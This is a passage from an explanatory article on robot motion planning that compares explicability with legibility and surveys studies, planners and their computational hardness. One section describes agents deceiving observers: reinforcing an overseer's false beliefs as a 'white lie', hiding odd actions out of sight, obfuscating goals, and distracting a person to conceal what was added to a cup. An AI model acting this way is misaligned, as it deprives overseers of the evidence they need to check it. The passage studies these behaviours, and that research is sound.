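The ratings for "neither goal" differed much more clearly. People who saw the path with a limit of 320 gave "neither goal" higher ratings than those who saw the path with a limit of 40 (t(57) = 5.7, p < .001). The difference is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind.

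The product formula may explain why the first experiment missed this. People had to choose between goals A and B, and that choice depends only on which is more likely. It therefore measures something close to closed-world legibility, which continues to rise as the detour grows. After the extreme detour in the example above, the observer is only 47% sure of A but would still pick A over B without hesitation, so an experiment has to ask about explicability to detect the drop.

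Everyone in the follow-up answered the same question about the same scene, so the question alone cannot explain why one path raised so much more suspicion than another. Asking about "neither goal" may still have suggested the idea to people, as the instructions in Sreedharan and colleagues' study may have done. However, the scene contained nothing else for the robot to head for. The follow-up is therefore the better evidence that extreme exaggeration leads people to doubt their understanding of the robot. It also favours an unknown-agent hypothesis over a rule that only makes the known goals more equal, although an observer could well do both.

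The studies provide less evidence about where the limit should be. The average score peaked at 40, but the scores for 20, 40, 80 and 320 were too close to separate reliably, and the follow-up tested no limits between 40 and 320. Both studies used a single scene with a point robot, so a limit of 40 in that scene's units of cost is little guide to the right limit for a robot arm in a kitchen.

Dragan and Srinivasa regard the choice of limit as an open problem. They suggest that the robot could learn it from the user or set it according to how ambiguous the scene is. They also expect the limit to be tighter for human movement, about which people have firm expectations.

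Ambiguity matters because the optimiser gives no weight to strangeness inside a fixed trust region, so it may use its whole allowance even when the direct path already makes the goal obvious. A planner whose observer has an unknown-agent hypothesis would stop sooner, since a detour that rules out an already unlikely goal gains less than it loses to M₀. But it needs a prior for M₀ and a count of the behaviours that a random agent might choose, and neither is easy to measure. A cost limit is cruder but requires only one number. As Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge, it keeps the robot away from behaviour that their model of the observer handles badly, but it doesn't correct the model.

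In some scenes, no path is both clear enough and normal enough, for example when the possible goals are so close together that only a bizarre detour would show which one the robot is heading for. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that the robot explicitly give way or ask for clarification when movement cannot resolve the ambiguity.

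## When explicable behaviour hides the goal

A robot can behave as people expect without making its goal clear. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* mentions an assistive arm that moves a cup correctly but does not reveal whether it will hand the cup over or set it down. Either action would be normal, so the movement surprises nobody, but the person in front of the arm does not know whether to hold out her hand.

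Explicability does not count this against the arm, and it can even favour ambiguous behaviour. As before, let A be the true goal, B the other goal and M₀ the unknown-agent hypothesis, and let a, b and u be the probability of a path under each, multiplied by that hypothesis's prior. The two measures are easiest to compare as odds:

- Explicability: the odds that one of her models is right are (a + b) / u.
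- Legibility: the odds that the goal is A are a / (b + u).

When a path fits the wrong goal better, b increases, which raises explicability and lowers legibility. So if two paths fit the true goal equally well and are equally likely for an agent acting at random, the more explicable path is the one that fits the other goals better.

To see the size of the effect, suppose a robot is heading for the leftmost of three goals and can cross a room in the centre or on the far left. Each goal has a prior of 0.3, and M₀ has a prior of 0.1. The probabilities are invented.

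| Crossing | Probability if left goal | If middle goal | If right goal | If random | Explicability | Belief in left goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Far left | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

A planner that maximises explicability picks the centre and gains 0.06. The observer then gives the true goal a probability of 0.24, lower than before the robot moved.

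People can find ordinary motion just as uninformative. In the *Legible Shared Autonomy* user study, 20 participants tried to identify the goal that the robot had inferred. They succeeded in 54 of 100 trials with standard assistance, 96 with a medium level of legibility and 99 with a high level. Some found the high level too assertive and preferred the medium one. The standard system omits legibility but doesn't aim for explicability, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much an explicable robot would conceal.

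### Three goals and one visible row

Lepers and colleagues tested planners for both properties on the same maze. The agent has to cross an open space to reach a goal on the left, in the middle or on the right. The observer knows where it starts and will know when it arrives. In between, she can see it only in one row of cells that it has to cross. She initially considers the three goals equally likely, and she expects a noisy-rational agent that loses 0.01 for every move.

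The explicable planner's penalty at each step is the observer's belief in M₀, the hypothesis that the agent is acting at random. When its true goal is the one on the left, the agent goes straight to the middle cell of the visible row and then takes the quickest route to the goal. An agent heading for any of the three goals might well appear in that cell, but one acting at random probably would not. The observer therefore soon stops suspecting random behaviour, but she learns little about which goal the agent is pursuing.

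The legible agent, with the same true goal, avoids the middle cell because appearing there would make the middle goal look more likely. It crosses at the far left of the row, then returns to that cell to be seen again. Lepers and colleagues describe several returns, but the travel costs they report correspond to about 16 moves instead of 14, enough for only one return.

In a smaller version of the maze, the explicable agent again appears in the middle of the visible row. When it disappears at the next step, the observer becomes more confident that it is not acting at random, because a random agent would have stayed in view half the time. She also leans towards the middle goal, and changes her mind only when the agent does not appear there. The legible agent avoids the middle cell, and Lepers and colleagues point out that this alone lowers her belief in the middle goal.

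The table compares each planner's score in the larger maze with the scores of two agents that ignore the observer. One always takes a shortest path, and the other follows the noisy-rational policy that the observer expects. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Measure and true goal | Planner for that measure | Shortest path | Noisy-rational policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicability, left goal | −1.05 | −1.51 | −3.09 |
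| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | −6.76 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | −7.59 |

The explicable agent and the shortest-path agent have the same travel cost, 0.13. The explicable agent does better only because it chooses, from the many shortest routes, one that shows it in the right place. Averaged over the trip, the observer's belief that the agent is acting at random is about 0.08 for the explicable agent and about 0.12 for the shortest-path agent.

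The noisy-rational agent ranks last, although it behaves exactly as the observer's model predicts. Its occasional mistakes look like random behaviour. It also takes about 22 moves, and each extra move adds a penalty. The most explicable agent is therefore more efficient than the one the observer expects.

The legibility scores include the cost of travel. Lepers and colleagues added it because waiting barely lowers the agent's score once the observer is nearly certain of the goal, and their algorithm had trouble finding a policy that reached the goal. Without the travel cost, the scores for the left-hand goal are −3.44 for the legible agent and −3.99 for the shortest-path agent. The legible agent scores 0.55 higher and incurs 0.02 more in travel cost.

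A legible agent may also choose a less expected route when the observer is likely to miss seeing the agent. In another maze, she notices the agent in a visible cell only half the time, so it takes a longer route with more visible cells, even though she thinks that route is less likely.

### Scoring one behaviour on both measures

Lepers and colleagues scored each planner only on the measure it was maximising, so their results do not show how explicable the legible agent was, or how legible the explicable one was. The two measures' scores also cannot be compared, since they are in different units and only one includes travel. The legible agent probably lost some explicability by returning to a cell, because an efficient agent would have no reason to do so. Lepers and colleagues have published their code, so it should be possible to check by scoring each policy with the other's reward.

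Few studies apply both measures to the same behaviour. Dragan and Srinivasa did so for HERB's two reaches, but they defined predictability for an observer who knows the goal, so their score does not measure whether a movement is expected because it would suit several goals. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* also proposes separate scores for predictability and legibility. The first is the average log-probability per step of the whole movement, given the actual goal, and the second is the probability of the actual goal at a chosen moment.

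Two studies with people come close to answering the question, but neither does. In *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (2023), the same participants rated a robot from 1 to 7 on legibility and on how closely its behaviour matched their expectations. However, the legibility rating measured how well they thought they understood why the robot moved as it did, and they could feel sure of their understanding but be wrong about the goal.

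The other study, *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), tested whether language models can judge how a robot's behaviour looks to people. Verma and colleagues first checked their test situations on 100 people. They wrote separate situations for explicable, legible and predictable behaviour, and asked only whether each behaviour had the property it was meant to illustrate, so nobody had to say whether the legible behaviour was also explicable. They deliberately left out mixed cases because these would require an agent to balance objectives that may compete.

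### When all of the observer's models are wrong

In the maze, the observer at least considers the true goal possible. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that explicable planning is most useful when the agent's true model isn't among those the observer considers and the agent can't explain itself. If she did consider it, the agent could usually just do what was best and she would understand.

Suppose the robot with the protruding arm can take the straight route safely by creeping past the wall, though this takes longer than the detour. If it does so, it meets the observer's expectations and makes her more confident in her model, which is wrong about the arm.

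This follows from the definition of explicability as 1 − P(M₀). M₀ is true here, so explicability is the probability she gives to something false, and an agent that maximises it makes her as confident as possible in a mistake. A surprising detour would at least have made her suspect she had missed something.

Sreedharan and colleagues accept that this can count as deception, since it reinforces false beliefs about the agent. They defend it as a white lie, because the agent has no malicious intent and acts only to make the interaction go smoothly. They also suggest a milder version, in which the agent considers only plans that are optimal in its true model and picks the one that best matches the observer's expectations. They call this a lie by omission. If the robot had two equally good detours, for example, it could take the one that looked more normal. It would not be taking a worse route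 to match her expectations, but it would still leave her mistaken about the arm.

The milder version does not make the robot's plan any worse, and it will not lead the robot into a danger that the observer has overlooked. But it works only if one of the robot's best plans happens to look normal.

The strength of the white-lie defence depends on what the observer will do with her false belief. If she only wants to walk past without being startled, the belief does her no harm. But in Sreedharan and colleagues' office example, the observer is a floor manager whose job is to check that the robot is working properly, and explicable behaviour takes away the evidence she needs. She may put a cabinet beside the straight route because she has never seen the robot have trouble there. The robot's good intentions don't help her, since she can't tell from its behaviour whether it is leading her to a true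 conclusion or a false one.

Chakraborti and colleagues note that when an observer cannot see everything, an agent can also stay explicable by keeping its odd actions out of sight. For example, a robot could take a detour behind a partition and come out where the observer expects it.

Sreedharan and colleagues' formula for deception does not distinguish explicable behaviour from other behaviour when the observer does not have the true model in mind. It scores a behaviour as −P(true model | behaviour), so the score rises as the observer's belief in the true model falls. They apply it to explicable plans and get a high score, because this observer gives the true model a probability of zero. But she gives it zero whatever the agent does, so a bizarre detour gets the same score as the straight route. To tell them apart, the formula would have to include how confident she is in her false models.

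A false belief cannot raise legibility in this way, because legibility measures only the probability the observer gives to the robot's true goal. Suppose the office robot is going to empty a bin, but the manager considers only coffee and mail deliveries possible. If it sets off along a path that suits both deliveries, its explicability is 0.97 but its legibility is zero. No other path would raise its legibility, because she has no model in which the robot empties the bin.

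Sreedharan and colleagues define legibility for a particular feature of the agent, such as its goal, so an observer who correctly infers the goal can still be wrong about everything else. Predictable behaviour can also leave the observer with false beliefs. In one of Lepers and colleagues' mazes, an agent rewarded only for choosing actions that the observer could predict got stuck moving down repeatedly. The observer predicted "down" correctly every time but believed that the agent was somewhere else.

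### Deception and obfuscation

A planner that can predict what an observer will infer can use the prediction to mislead her. Research on deceptive planning divides deception into simulation, which means showing something false, and dissimulation, which means hiding what is real. (Chakraborti and colleagues use the two terms the other way round.) *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) links simulation to exaggerated movement and dissimulation to ambiguous movement. In simulation, the agent exaggerates its movement as it would in legible motion, but towards a goal it does not have.

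An agent usually can't hide its goal for the whole trip. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) explains that Masters and Sardina call a step deceptive if some other goal looks at least as likely as the real one. Every path has a last deceptive point, after which the real goal looks most likely. Within a certain distance of the goal, deception is no longer worth the effort and the agent should go straight there.

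Sreedharan and colleagues measure obfuscation by the entropy of the observer's beliefs, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each hypothesis. Entropy is zero when the observer is certain and highest when she thinks all the hypotheses are equally likely. Using the earlier figures for the office robot, the entropy is 1.15 bits for the path that suits coffee and mail equally well and 0.45 bits for the path that suits only coffee. The first path is also the most explicable of the four routes, so a robot could take it to hide its goal without arousing suspicion. The route that is equally poor for both deliveries has an even higher entropy, 1.47 bits, but much of the manager's uncertainty is about whether she understands the robot at all.

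With small changes, the same planner can either convey a goal or hide it. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) considers an observer who receives only partial information about each action and works out afterwards which goals the agent could have achieved. A plan that achieves the true goal is j-legible if the observations are consistent with at most j goals, and k-ambiguous if they are consistent with at least k. One that leaves exactly two possible goals is therefore both 2-legible and 2-ambiguous.

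The same search finds both legible plans and plans that hide the goal, using a different stopping test and a different estimate of which plans look promising for each. Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrated it on a robot that has to add sugar to a cup while a person watches. To be legible, the robot asks the person to pass a container labelled "sugar" and uses it. To keep the recipe secret, the robot asks the person to stir, to distract them, and uses an unlabelled container, so the person can't tell whether it added sugar or salt.

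This observer considers only which goals are possible, not how efficiently the agent pursued them. An obfuscating plan can therefore include what Kulkarni and colleagues call "time-wasting" actions without making her suspicious. In their blocks problems, the obfuscating plans produced 9.3 observations on average and the legible ones 6.9. An observer who expected efficiency might notice the difference. A legible plan, however, may not exist. The planner could not solve 3 of the 15 blocks problems when it had to leave at most three goals possible.

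### When the two measures agree

Explicability and legibility do not conflict when the agent cannot change how ambiguous its goal is to the observer. For an open-world observer, legibility is explicability multiplied by closed-world legibility, so if closed-world legibility is the same for every path, legibility and explicability rank the paths in the same order.

In the simplest case, there is only one plausible goal, such as the only object on a table. Closed-world legibility is then 1, and the two measures are equal. The robot only has to reach for the object normally, and the observer will know its goal.

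The measures also agree when every available path is equally ambiguous. Suppose the office robot has to go down a corridor before the routes to the coffee and the mail divide. If nothing it does in the corridor favours either delivery, closed-world legibility is always 0.5. Moving normally is then the most legible thing it can do, because the manager won't think it has broken down, but she still doesn't learn the goal.

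A third case is a goal between two others, where the most legible path is the direct one, which the observer also expects. In the maze with three goals, legible and explicable behaviour agree only in part. When the true goal is the middle one, both agents cross the visible row at the middle cell, but the legible agent then keeps going back to be seen there again. This raises its travel cost from 0.11 to 0.18, adding about eight moves to a trip of twelve.

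## Planning for both at once

A planner that aims for both explicability and legibility needs a rule for how much of one to give up for the other. It can maximise a weighted sum of the two scores, or maximise one score while keeping the other above a set minimum.

### A weighted sum or a limit

In symbols, the planner either maximises

legibility + w × explicability

or maximises legibility subject to

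explicability ≥ limit

The designer chooses w or the limit, and can also swap which measure is optimized and which is constrained. For a robot handing over a cup, the planner might look for the most explicable movement that brings the observer's belief in the true goal to 0.75 by the halfway point.

The direct path, mild detour and extreme detour from the earlier example show how the two rules work. The legibility scores here are the closed-world ones, so that suspicion of the robot counts only towards explicability.

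| Path | Explicability | Closed-world legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Mild detour | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Extreme detour | 0.48 | 0.99 |

The weighted sum picks the extreme detour if w is below about 0.33, the mild detour if w is between about 0.33 and about 11, and the direct path if w is higher. A limit of 0.4 allows the extreme detour, a limit of 0.9 results in the mild detour, and a limit of 0.97 leaves only the direct path.

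Some compromIse paths can be selected only by setting a limit, not by choosing a weight. Suppose a fourth path has an explicability of 0.70 and a legibility of 0.88. It beats the mild detour only if w is below about 0.2 and the extreme detour only if w is above about 0.5, so no weight selects it, but a limit of 0.65 does.

To set a weight, the designer has to know how much surprise to accept for a given gain in clarity. The right weight can vary from task to task, as Persiani and Hellström found with their penalty on plan length. Length is only a rough measure of strangeness, but choosing a weight for it poses the same difficulty. A small penalty removed most of the excess length in logistics problems but left plans for the blocks problems about two and a half times as long as the optimal ones. A penalty ten times as large removed the excess length in the blocks problems, but it also removed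 the whole gain in legibility.

Their results also show why some penalty is necessary. Without one, doubling the number of candidate plans from 100 to 200 raised the average gain in legibility from 43% to 54%, but the plans went from 1.47 to 2.09 times the optimal length. The plans became stranger because the more thorough search was better at finding those with high scores.

To set a limit, the designer has to know how much strangeness people will tolerate, but not how much added clarity would justify it. Dragan and Srinivasa's trust region is such a limit, applied to the cost of the path. However, there may be no plan that satisfies the limit, and a planner that stays within it will give up a lot of explicability for a tiny gain in legibility. If actions have random effects and the limit applies only to the average, the agent may also behave normally on most trips and bizarrely on a few.

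If legibility is adjustable, as in the 2025 diffusion model for robot motion, the person working with the robot can make the choice instead.

### Three paths through a maze

Miura and Zilberstein combined the two properties in their 2021 paper, using the maze in which the agent heads for goal A or goal B. They plotted the agent's path under three different rewards:

- With a reward for legibility alone, the agent makes a detour to the south to show that it is not going to B.
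- With a reward for explicability alone, it makes direct progress towards its goal.
- With both, it still goes south, but the detour is smaller.

The detour shrinks because moving away from both goals makes the agent look random. Earlier, a step south had a probability of 0.08 for an agent heading for A, 0.05 for one heading for B, and 0.11 for one acting at random. For simplicity, we assume these probabilities stay the same for every further step south. The open-world observer starts with a belief of 0.45 in each goal and 0.10 in M₀, the unknown-agent hypothesis.

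| Steps south | Belief in A, closed-world observer | Belief in A, open-world observer | Belief in M₀, open-world observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Every step south helps the closed-world observer rule out B. For the open-world observer, the third step does more to suggest that the agent is acting randomly than to rule out B, so the agent should turn after two steps.

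Miura and Zilberstein do not state their weights, and the table suggests they may not have needed any. Once M₀ is among the observer's hypotheses, rewarding her belief in the true goal already discourages strange behaviour, so a separate penalty for M₀ counts her suspicion twice. If the reward is her belief in A minus her belief in M₀, it is 0.35 at the start, 0.36 after one step and 0.31 after two, so the agent should turn after one step. A designer might want this extra caution if, for example, a suspicious observer is likely to switch the robot off. The weight would then represent the harm suspicion does beyond reducing legibility.

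The same runaway behaviour appears when the agent is conveying an ability. In Miura and Zilberstein's blocks problem, a capable robot picks up the oddly shaped block R to show that it can handle such a block. If the planner ignores explicability, the robot can keep picking R up. If each pick-up were four times as likely for a capable robot as for an incapable one, the observer's belief that the robot is capable would rise from 0.50 to 0.80, then 0.94, then 0.98. Each repetition adds less to that belief but is as pointless as the last for a robot of either type, so including explicability gives the planner a reason to stop.

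### How hard the planning is

Planning is much harder here than in an ordinary Markov decision process because the reward depends on the observer's beliefs, which depend on everything the agent has done so far. Miura and Zilberstein measure the difficulty by asking whether, given an OAMDP with a Bayesian observer and a fixed number of time steps, there is a policy whose expected reward reaches a given threshold.

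They prove that this question is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time.

The proof that the question is in PSPACE represents everything that could happen under a policy as a tree. A program can check the tree one branch at a time, reusing the same memory for each branch.

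The proof that solving an OAMDP is as hard as any problem in PSPACE starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula such as "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true" holds. In the OAMDP built from the formula, chance picks a value for each "for every" variable and the agent picks one for each "there is" variable. Each variable has its own type, and the observer's belief in that type falls to zero if the variable is false, so her beliefs record all the choices. The final reward is 1 if those choices make the formula true and 0 otherwise, so the agent can guarantee a reward of 1 exactly when the formula holds. In the example, the agent does this by always giving y the opposite value to x.

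Finding the best policy is NP-hard even when nothing happens by chance and the agent must use a stationary policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

No known polynomial-time algorithm solves all NP-hard problems, let alone all PSPACE-complete ones. But the hardness results concern the worst case, and both proofs use rewards built to test a logical formula, so they do not establish that the usual rewards for legibility or explicability are equally hard to maximise. Combining the two keeps the problem in PSPACE as long as the combined reward can be computed with a modest amount of memory. Models in which the observer also acts and reasons about the agent are thought to be considerably harder.

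### Finding a good enough plan

Miura and Zilberstein tried an exact method and an approximate one on the maze, blocks and crosswalk problems. The exact method, AO*, gradually builds a plan that covers every possible outcome. Given an hour and 2 GB of memory, it failed on the legible maze and on the crosswalk problem in which the car conveys that it has seen the pedestrian. It did better on the blocks problems, where it could skip much of the search.

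The approximate method, UCT, is a form of tree search. It simulates many possible futures, choosing actions by a score:

estimated value of the action + C × √(2 log N / n)

N is the number of times the simulations have reached this point, n is the number of times they have tried this action here, and C sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for actions that have rarely been tried, so the search occasionally returns to them but mostly tries actions that have done well.

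Miura and Zilberstein ran UCT with up to 100,000 simulations per problem and compared the results with the best policy for the task alone. UCT improved on that policy in every case except the maze with a reward for explicability alone, where that policy was already the best. An agent whose observer has an accurate model of it can therefore be explicable without special planning, but it usually has to plan for legibility.

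Planning further ahead generally made the problems harder, but this did not happen in the blocks problem that combined capability with explicability, because the robot could settle the observer's belief in the first few steps.

UCT eventually finds the best policy, but it offers no guarantee about the policy it has when time runs out. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) presents two methods that do come with guarantees. Both treat the observer's belief as part of the state. With a Bayesian observer, the current state and her current belief together contain everything about the past that matters, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. Her belief can take infinitely many values, so the methods work with a regular grid of beliefs, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2.

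The first method, Grid-VI, repeatedly updates the value of every point on the grid. The second, Grid-RTDP, uses estimates to focus on promising states. When stopped early, Grid-RTDP performed about as well as the existing method, which has no guarantees.

A grid of beliefs grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible beliefs over two goals, 66 when M₀ is added as a third hypothesis, and 1,001 with five hypotheses. Planning for both properties therefore adds computation even if the reward stays simple.

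Lepers and colleagues (2025), who study observers with a partial view, also plan over pairs of a state and a belief, but they use heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which keeps an upper and a lower bound on how well the agent can do and narrows the gap between them. But the best achievable value can jump when the observer's belief changes only slightly, so the value at one belief may be a poor guide to the value at a nearby one.

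### Explaining the odd plan

All these planners treat the observer's model as fixed. If the agent can change that model, it may not have to choose between a good plan and an expected one.

In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti and colleagues let the agent correct some of the observer's mistakes before it acts. Their planner, MEGA, looks for a plan and an explanation that together minimise

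length of explanation + α × extra cost of the plan to the agent

The explanation's length is the number of facts the agent has to tell the observer, and the plan must be optimal in her model once she has heard them. When α = 0, extra cost doesn't matter, so the agent picks the plan that needs the least explaining. When α is high, it picks its own best plan and explains whatever is necessary.

In one demonstration, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside follows an old map. The commander expects the robot to take a corridor that rubble has since blocked, so even the most explicable plan needs some explanation. The robot can stay close to the expected route, which means clearing some rubble, and report one change to the map. Or it can take its best route, through a collapsed wall, and report three changes.

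The planner has to search through possible versions of the observer's model and solve a new planning problem for each. In tests on two standard planning problems, this took at most 45 seconds when the two models differed in two facts, but up to 93 minutes when they differed in ten.

Chakraborti and colleagues then had 27 people play the commander in a game. Each person saw 12 maps with a plan drawn on them and judged whether it was the best plan. Players earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Each plan was the robot's best plan, the plan that looked best on the commander's map, or a balanced plan between the two.

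| Plan | Average length of explanation | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable plan | none | 16 |

On these averages, the balanced plan has the lowest total if α is between about 0.13 and 0.5. It cuts the explanation by more than half and raises the plan's cost by about half, which looks like a sensible compromise for the robot. But participants asked for explanations about as often for balanced plans as for the robot's best ones, and significantly less often only for fully explicable plans. Making a plan somewhat less strange may not stop it from looking wrong to someone who is checking whether it is the best one.

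Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed this to caution, because they had warned participants of a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible plan. People may also not be very good at finding the shortest route. Some participants asked far more readily than others, so a single value of α would not suit everyone. The reported counts are also puzzling, because 27 people judging 12 maps each makes 324 cases, but the article reports 447.

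Explanation works when the observer is wrong about a fact. If she learns that the robot's arm sticks out, she will expect its detour. Explanation helps less when the robot swings wide only to show its goal, because no fact about its arm or surroundings makes that route efficient.

### Sending a message

The robot could instead tell the observer its goal, or something about that goal, and keep its path normal. Miura and Zilberstein added messages to the OAMDP in 2024. At each time step, the agent chooses an action and may also send a message. Each message carries a penalty, and the observer does not trust messages completely.

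In the experiments, the observer expects the agent to send a true message 40% of the time, a false one 10% of the time, and no message the rest of the time. Suppose each possible goal is either blue or green and either a square or a circle, so that two of the four messages ("blue", "green", "square" and "circle") are true of it. The message "green" then has a probability of 0.2 if the goal is green and 0.05 if it is blue. Receiving it multiplies the odds of any green goal over any blue one by four.

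The best plans combine words and movement. In one example with five goals, no single message or efficient first move identifies the agent's goal, C, but the agent conveys it without a detour by using both. It first heads north-east, which fits A, C and E but not B and D. It then sends "green", which makes E less likely, and "square", which makes A less likely, leaving C. The agent waits to send "green" until its movement has made D unlikely, because "green" alone would have left D as a possibility.

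Messages can also help an observer interpret accidents. In another example problem, a robot arm sorting rubbish sometimes drops an item in the wrong bin. If a nappy lands in the compost, an observer can't tell whether the arm slipped or the robot's model wrongly assigns nappies to that bin. If the robot announces the intended bin, she can tell which happened.

The planning problem stays PSPACE-complete, but there are more choices to search. With nine movements and five message options, ordinary tree search must try 45 combinations at every decision point. Miura and Zilberstein split each choice into two stages, so the search can drop an unhelpful message without trying it with every movement. In 90 randomly generated problems, this helped most in the sorting task and rarely made the search worse.

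These experiments rewarded the agent for conveying or hiding its goal, not for being explicable, and used only simulated observers, so they do not measure how much unexpected behavior an agent can avoid by sending a message. A message is also little use to someone who can't hear it or doesn't know what it means.

### Changing the surroundings

Designers can sometimes remove the conflict before the robot starts work. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot waiter that cannot pass between two tables. The customers don't know this and expect it to take the short way through. If the restaurant puts up barriers between the tables, the customers will expect the robot to go the long way round, as it was going to do anyway.

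The barriers cost money once, while a puzzling route surprises people every time. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the surprise wears off, so that each repetition counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Over T repetitions, the total is

surprise of one trip × (1 − 0.9ᵀ) / (1 − 0.9)

With the discount, ten trips count about 6.5 times as much as one. The program compares this total with the cost of the barriers and of the robot's own plans. There were six possible places for a barrier, which gave it 64 layouts to choose from. It added no barriers when the robot would serve each customer once, but did when it would serve each one ten times. The discount crudely represents people getting used to a robot, an effect the Bayesian definition of explicability omits.

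They also tested the method on three standard planning problems, with 20 design tasks for each. For a single round of work, the changes reduced the inexplicability score by 85% in a blocks problem, 59% in grid navigation and 29% in a delivery problem. The robot's plans did not get longer in grid navigation, because the change only ruled out diagonal moves that people had wrongly expected. In the other two problems, the robot had to perform extra actions, which made its plans 8–10% longer.

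That extra work can outweigh the benefit over time. In one delivery problem, the program made changes for a short run of work but none for 50 rounds. By the end of 50 rounds, people's surprise would have faded, but the robot would still be taking the extra actions. Some of the changes were rules that someone would have to tell people about, so they would work much like explanations.

Changing the surroundings can also make an ordinary path more legible. In the earlier example with two goals close together, moving the goals further apart raises the observer's belief in the true goal more than having the robot move sideways does (0.86 against 0.74), and it doesn't make the robot look odd.

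### When each property is worth more

If the conflict remains, the right balance depends on what the observer needs to do. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment from Dragan's thesis that compared legible, predictable and purely functional motion while people worked beside a robot.

The 18 participants prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to guess which one and fetch ingredients from bins of the same colour. Each round had four orders. In the first, the cups were far apart, so the robot's goal was easy to guess. In the second and fourth, only one cup was left in that part of the table. The third order was the main test because the two remaining cups stood close together and further from the robot.

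Each participant did one round with each type of motion, in varied order. All the movements took the same time. For functional motion, the researchers generated several paths and used the least legible one, so the experiment shows how bad such motion can be, not how bad it usually is.

On the third order, people identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. People took much longer with functional motion than with either of the others (p < .0001). On the first order, there was no difference between legible and predictable motion.

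The earlier guesses did not clearly help people finish sooner. The last ingredient reached the tray sooner with legible motion for 15 of the 18 participants, but the average difference from predictable motion was not significant (p = .27). In the videos, some participants guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to make sure. The robot generally took longer to do its part than the person did, so faster guesses would seldom have completed an order sooner. Every movement also lasted equally long, so the experiment left out the extra time a wider swing would normally take.

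Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible robot overall, and it did significantly better than the predictable one when they had to say which was fastest, easiest and best. On the rating scales for trust, fluency and similar qualities, it tended to score higher than the predictable one, but not significantly. Both scored higher than the functional robot on every scale.

Surprisingly, participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the predictable motion, even though they had practised with predictable motion beforehand. Some described the legible reach as natural or direct, and some thought the predictable reach had started towards the wrong cup. Dragan and colleagues suggest that people came to see whichever motion was easier to work with as the one they would have expected.

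To check this, they asked 16 other people online which motion better matched their expectations, with no task to coordinate. About 70% of the choices were for the predictable motion (p = .0251). That p-value fits 22 choices out of 32, which would mean each person chose twice. Treating two choices by the same person as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If each person were counted once, a similar share, 11 out of 16, would give a p-value of about 0.11. The explanation is plausible, but the follow-up is too small to confirm it.

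If it is right, a moderate exaggeration reduces explicability less when people need the information than when they are only watching. Dragan and colleagues recommend legible motion for ambiguous tasks in which people have to coordinate with the robot. They recommend predictable motion when people are close by but the goal is obvious or does not affect what they do, since a surprising movement could make them uncomfortable without helping them. Functional motion may be enough when nobody is nearby and the work needs no coordination, as with repetitive jobs on a factory floor.

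## Observers who expect to be signalled to

Most of the results so far assume an observer who does not suspect that the agent is planning for her benefit. People often do suspect this. If a colleague lifts a cup unusually slowly and carries it in a wide arc to the left, you may well realise that he wants you to notice where it is going. If people can think about robots in the same way, a robot's detour may stop looking strange, and explicability and legibility may no longer conflict.

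The argument runs as follows:

1. Behaviour is explicable if the observer has a model of the agent that accounts for it.
2. An observer who expects signals has a model in which the agent is heading for A and wants her to know it.
3. An agent like that would probably take a detour that distinguishes A from B.
4. Her model therefore accounts for the detour, which makes it explicable.
5. The detour is still legible, because an agent signalling B would have swung the other way.

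How much difference this makes depends on how likely she thinks it is that the agent is signalling. To work that out, we need to know how a signalling agent behaves. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give a simple rule for an agent that is showing its goal:

P(path | showing A) ∝ P(A | path)^α

P(A | path) is the probability an unsuspecting observer assigns to A given the path, and α sets how strongly the agent prefers the clearest path.

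The table applies this rule, with α = 1, to the earlier example of a direct path, a mild detour and an extreme one. The signalling agent can also choose the mirror images of the two detours, which suggest B. The unknown-agent hypothesis, M₀, still has a prior of 0.10. The columns differ in how much of the remaining 0.90 the observer gives to signalling agents.

| Path | Explicability, no signalling | Belief in A, no signalling | Explicability, 5% signalling | Belief in A, 5% signalling | Explicability, 50% signalling | Belief in A, 50% signalling |
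|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Mild detour | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
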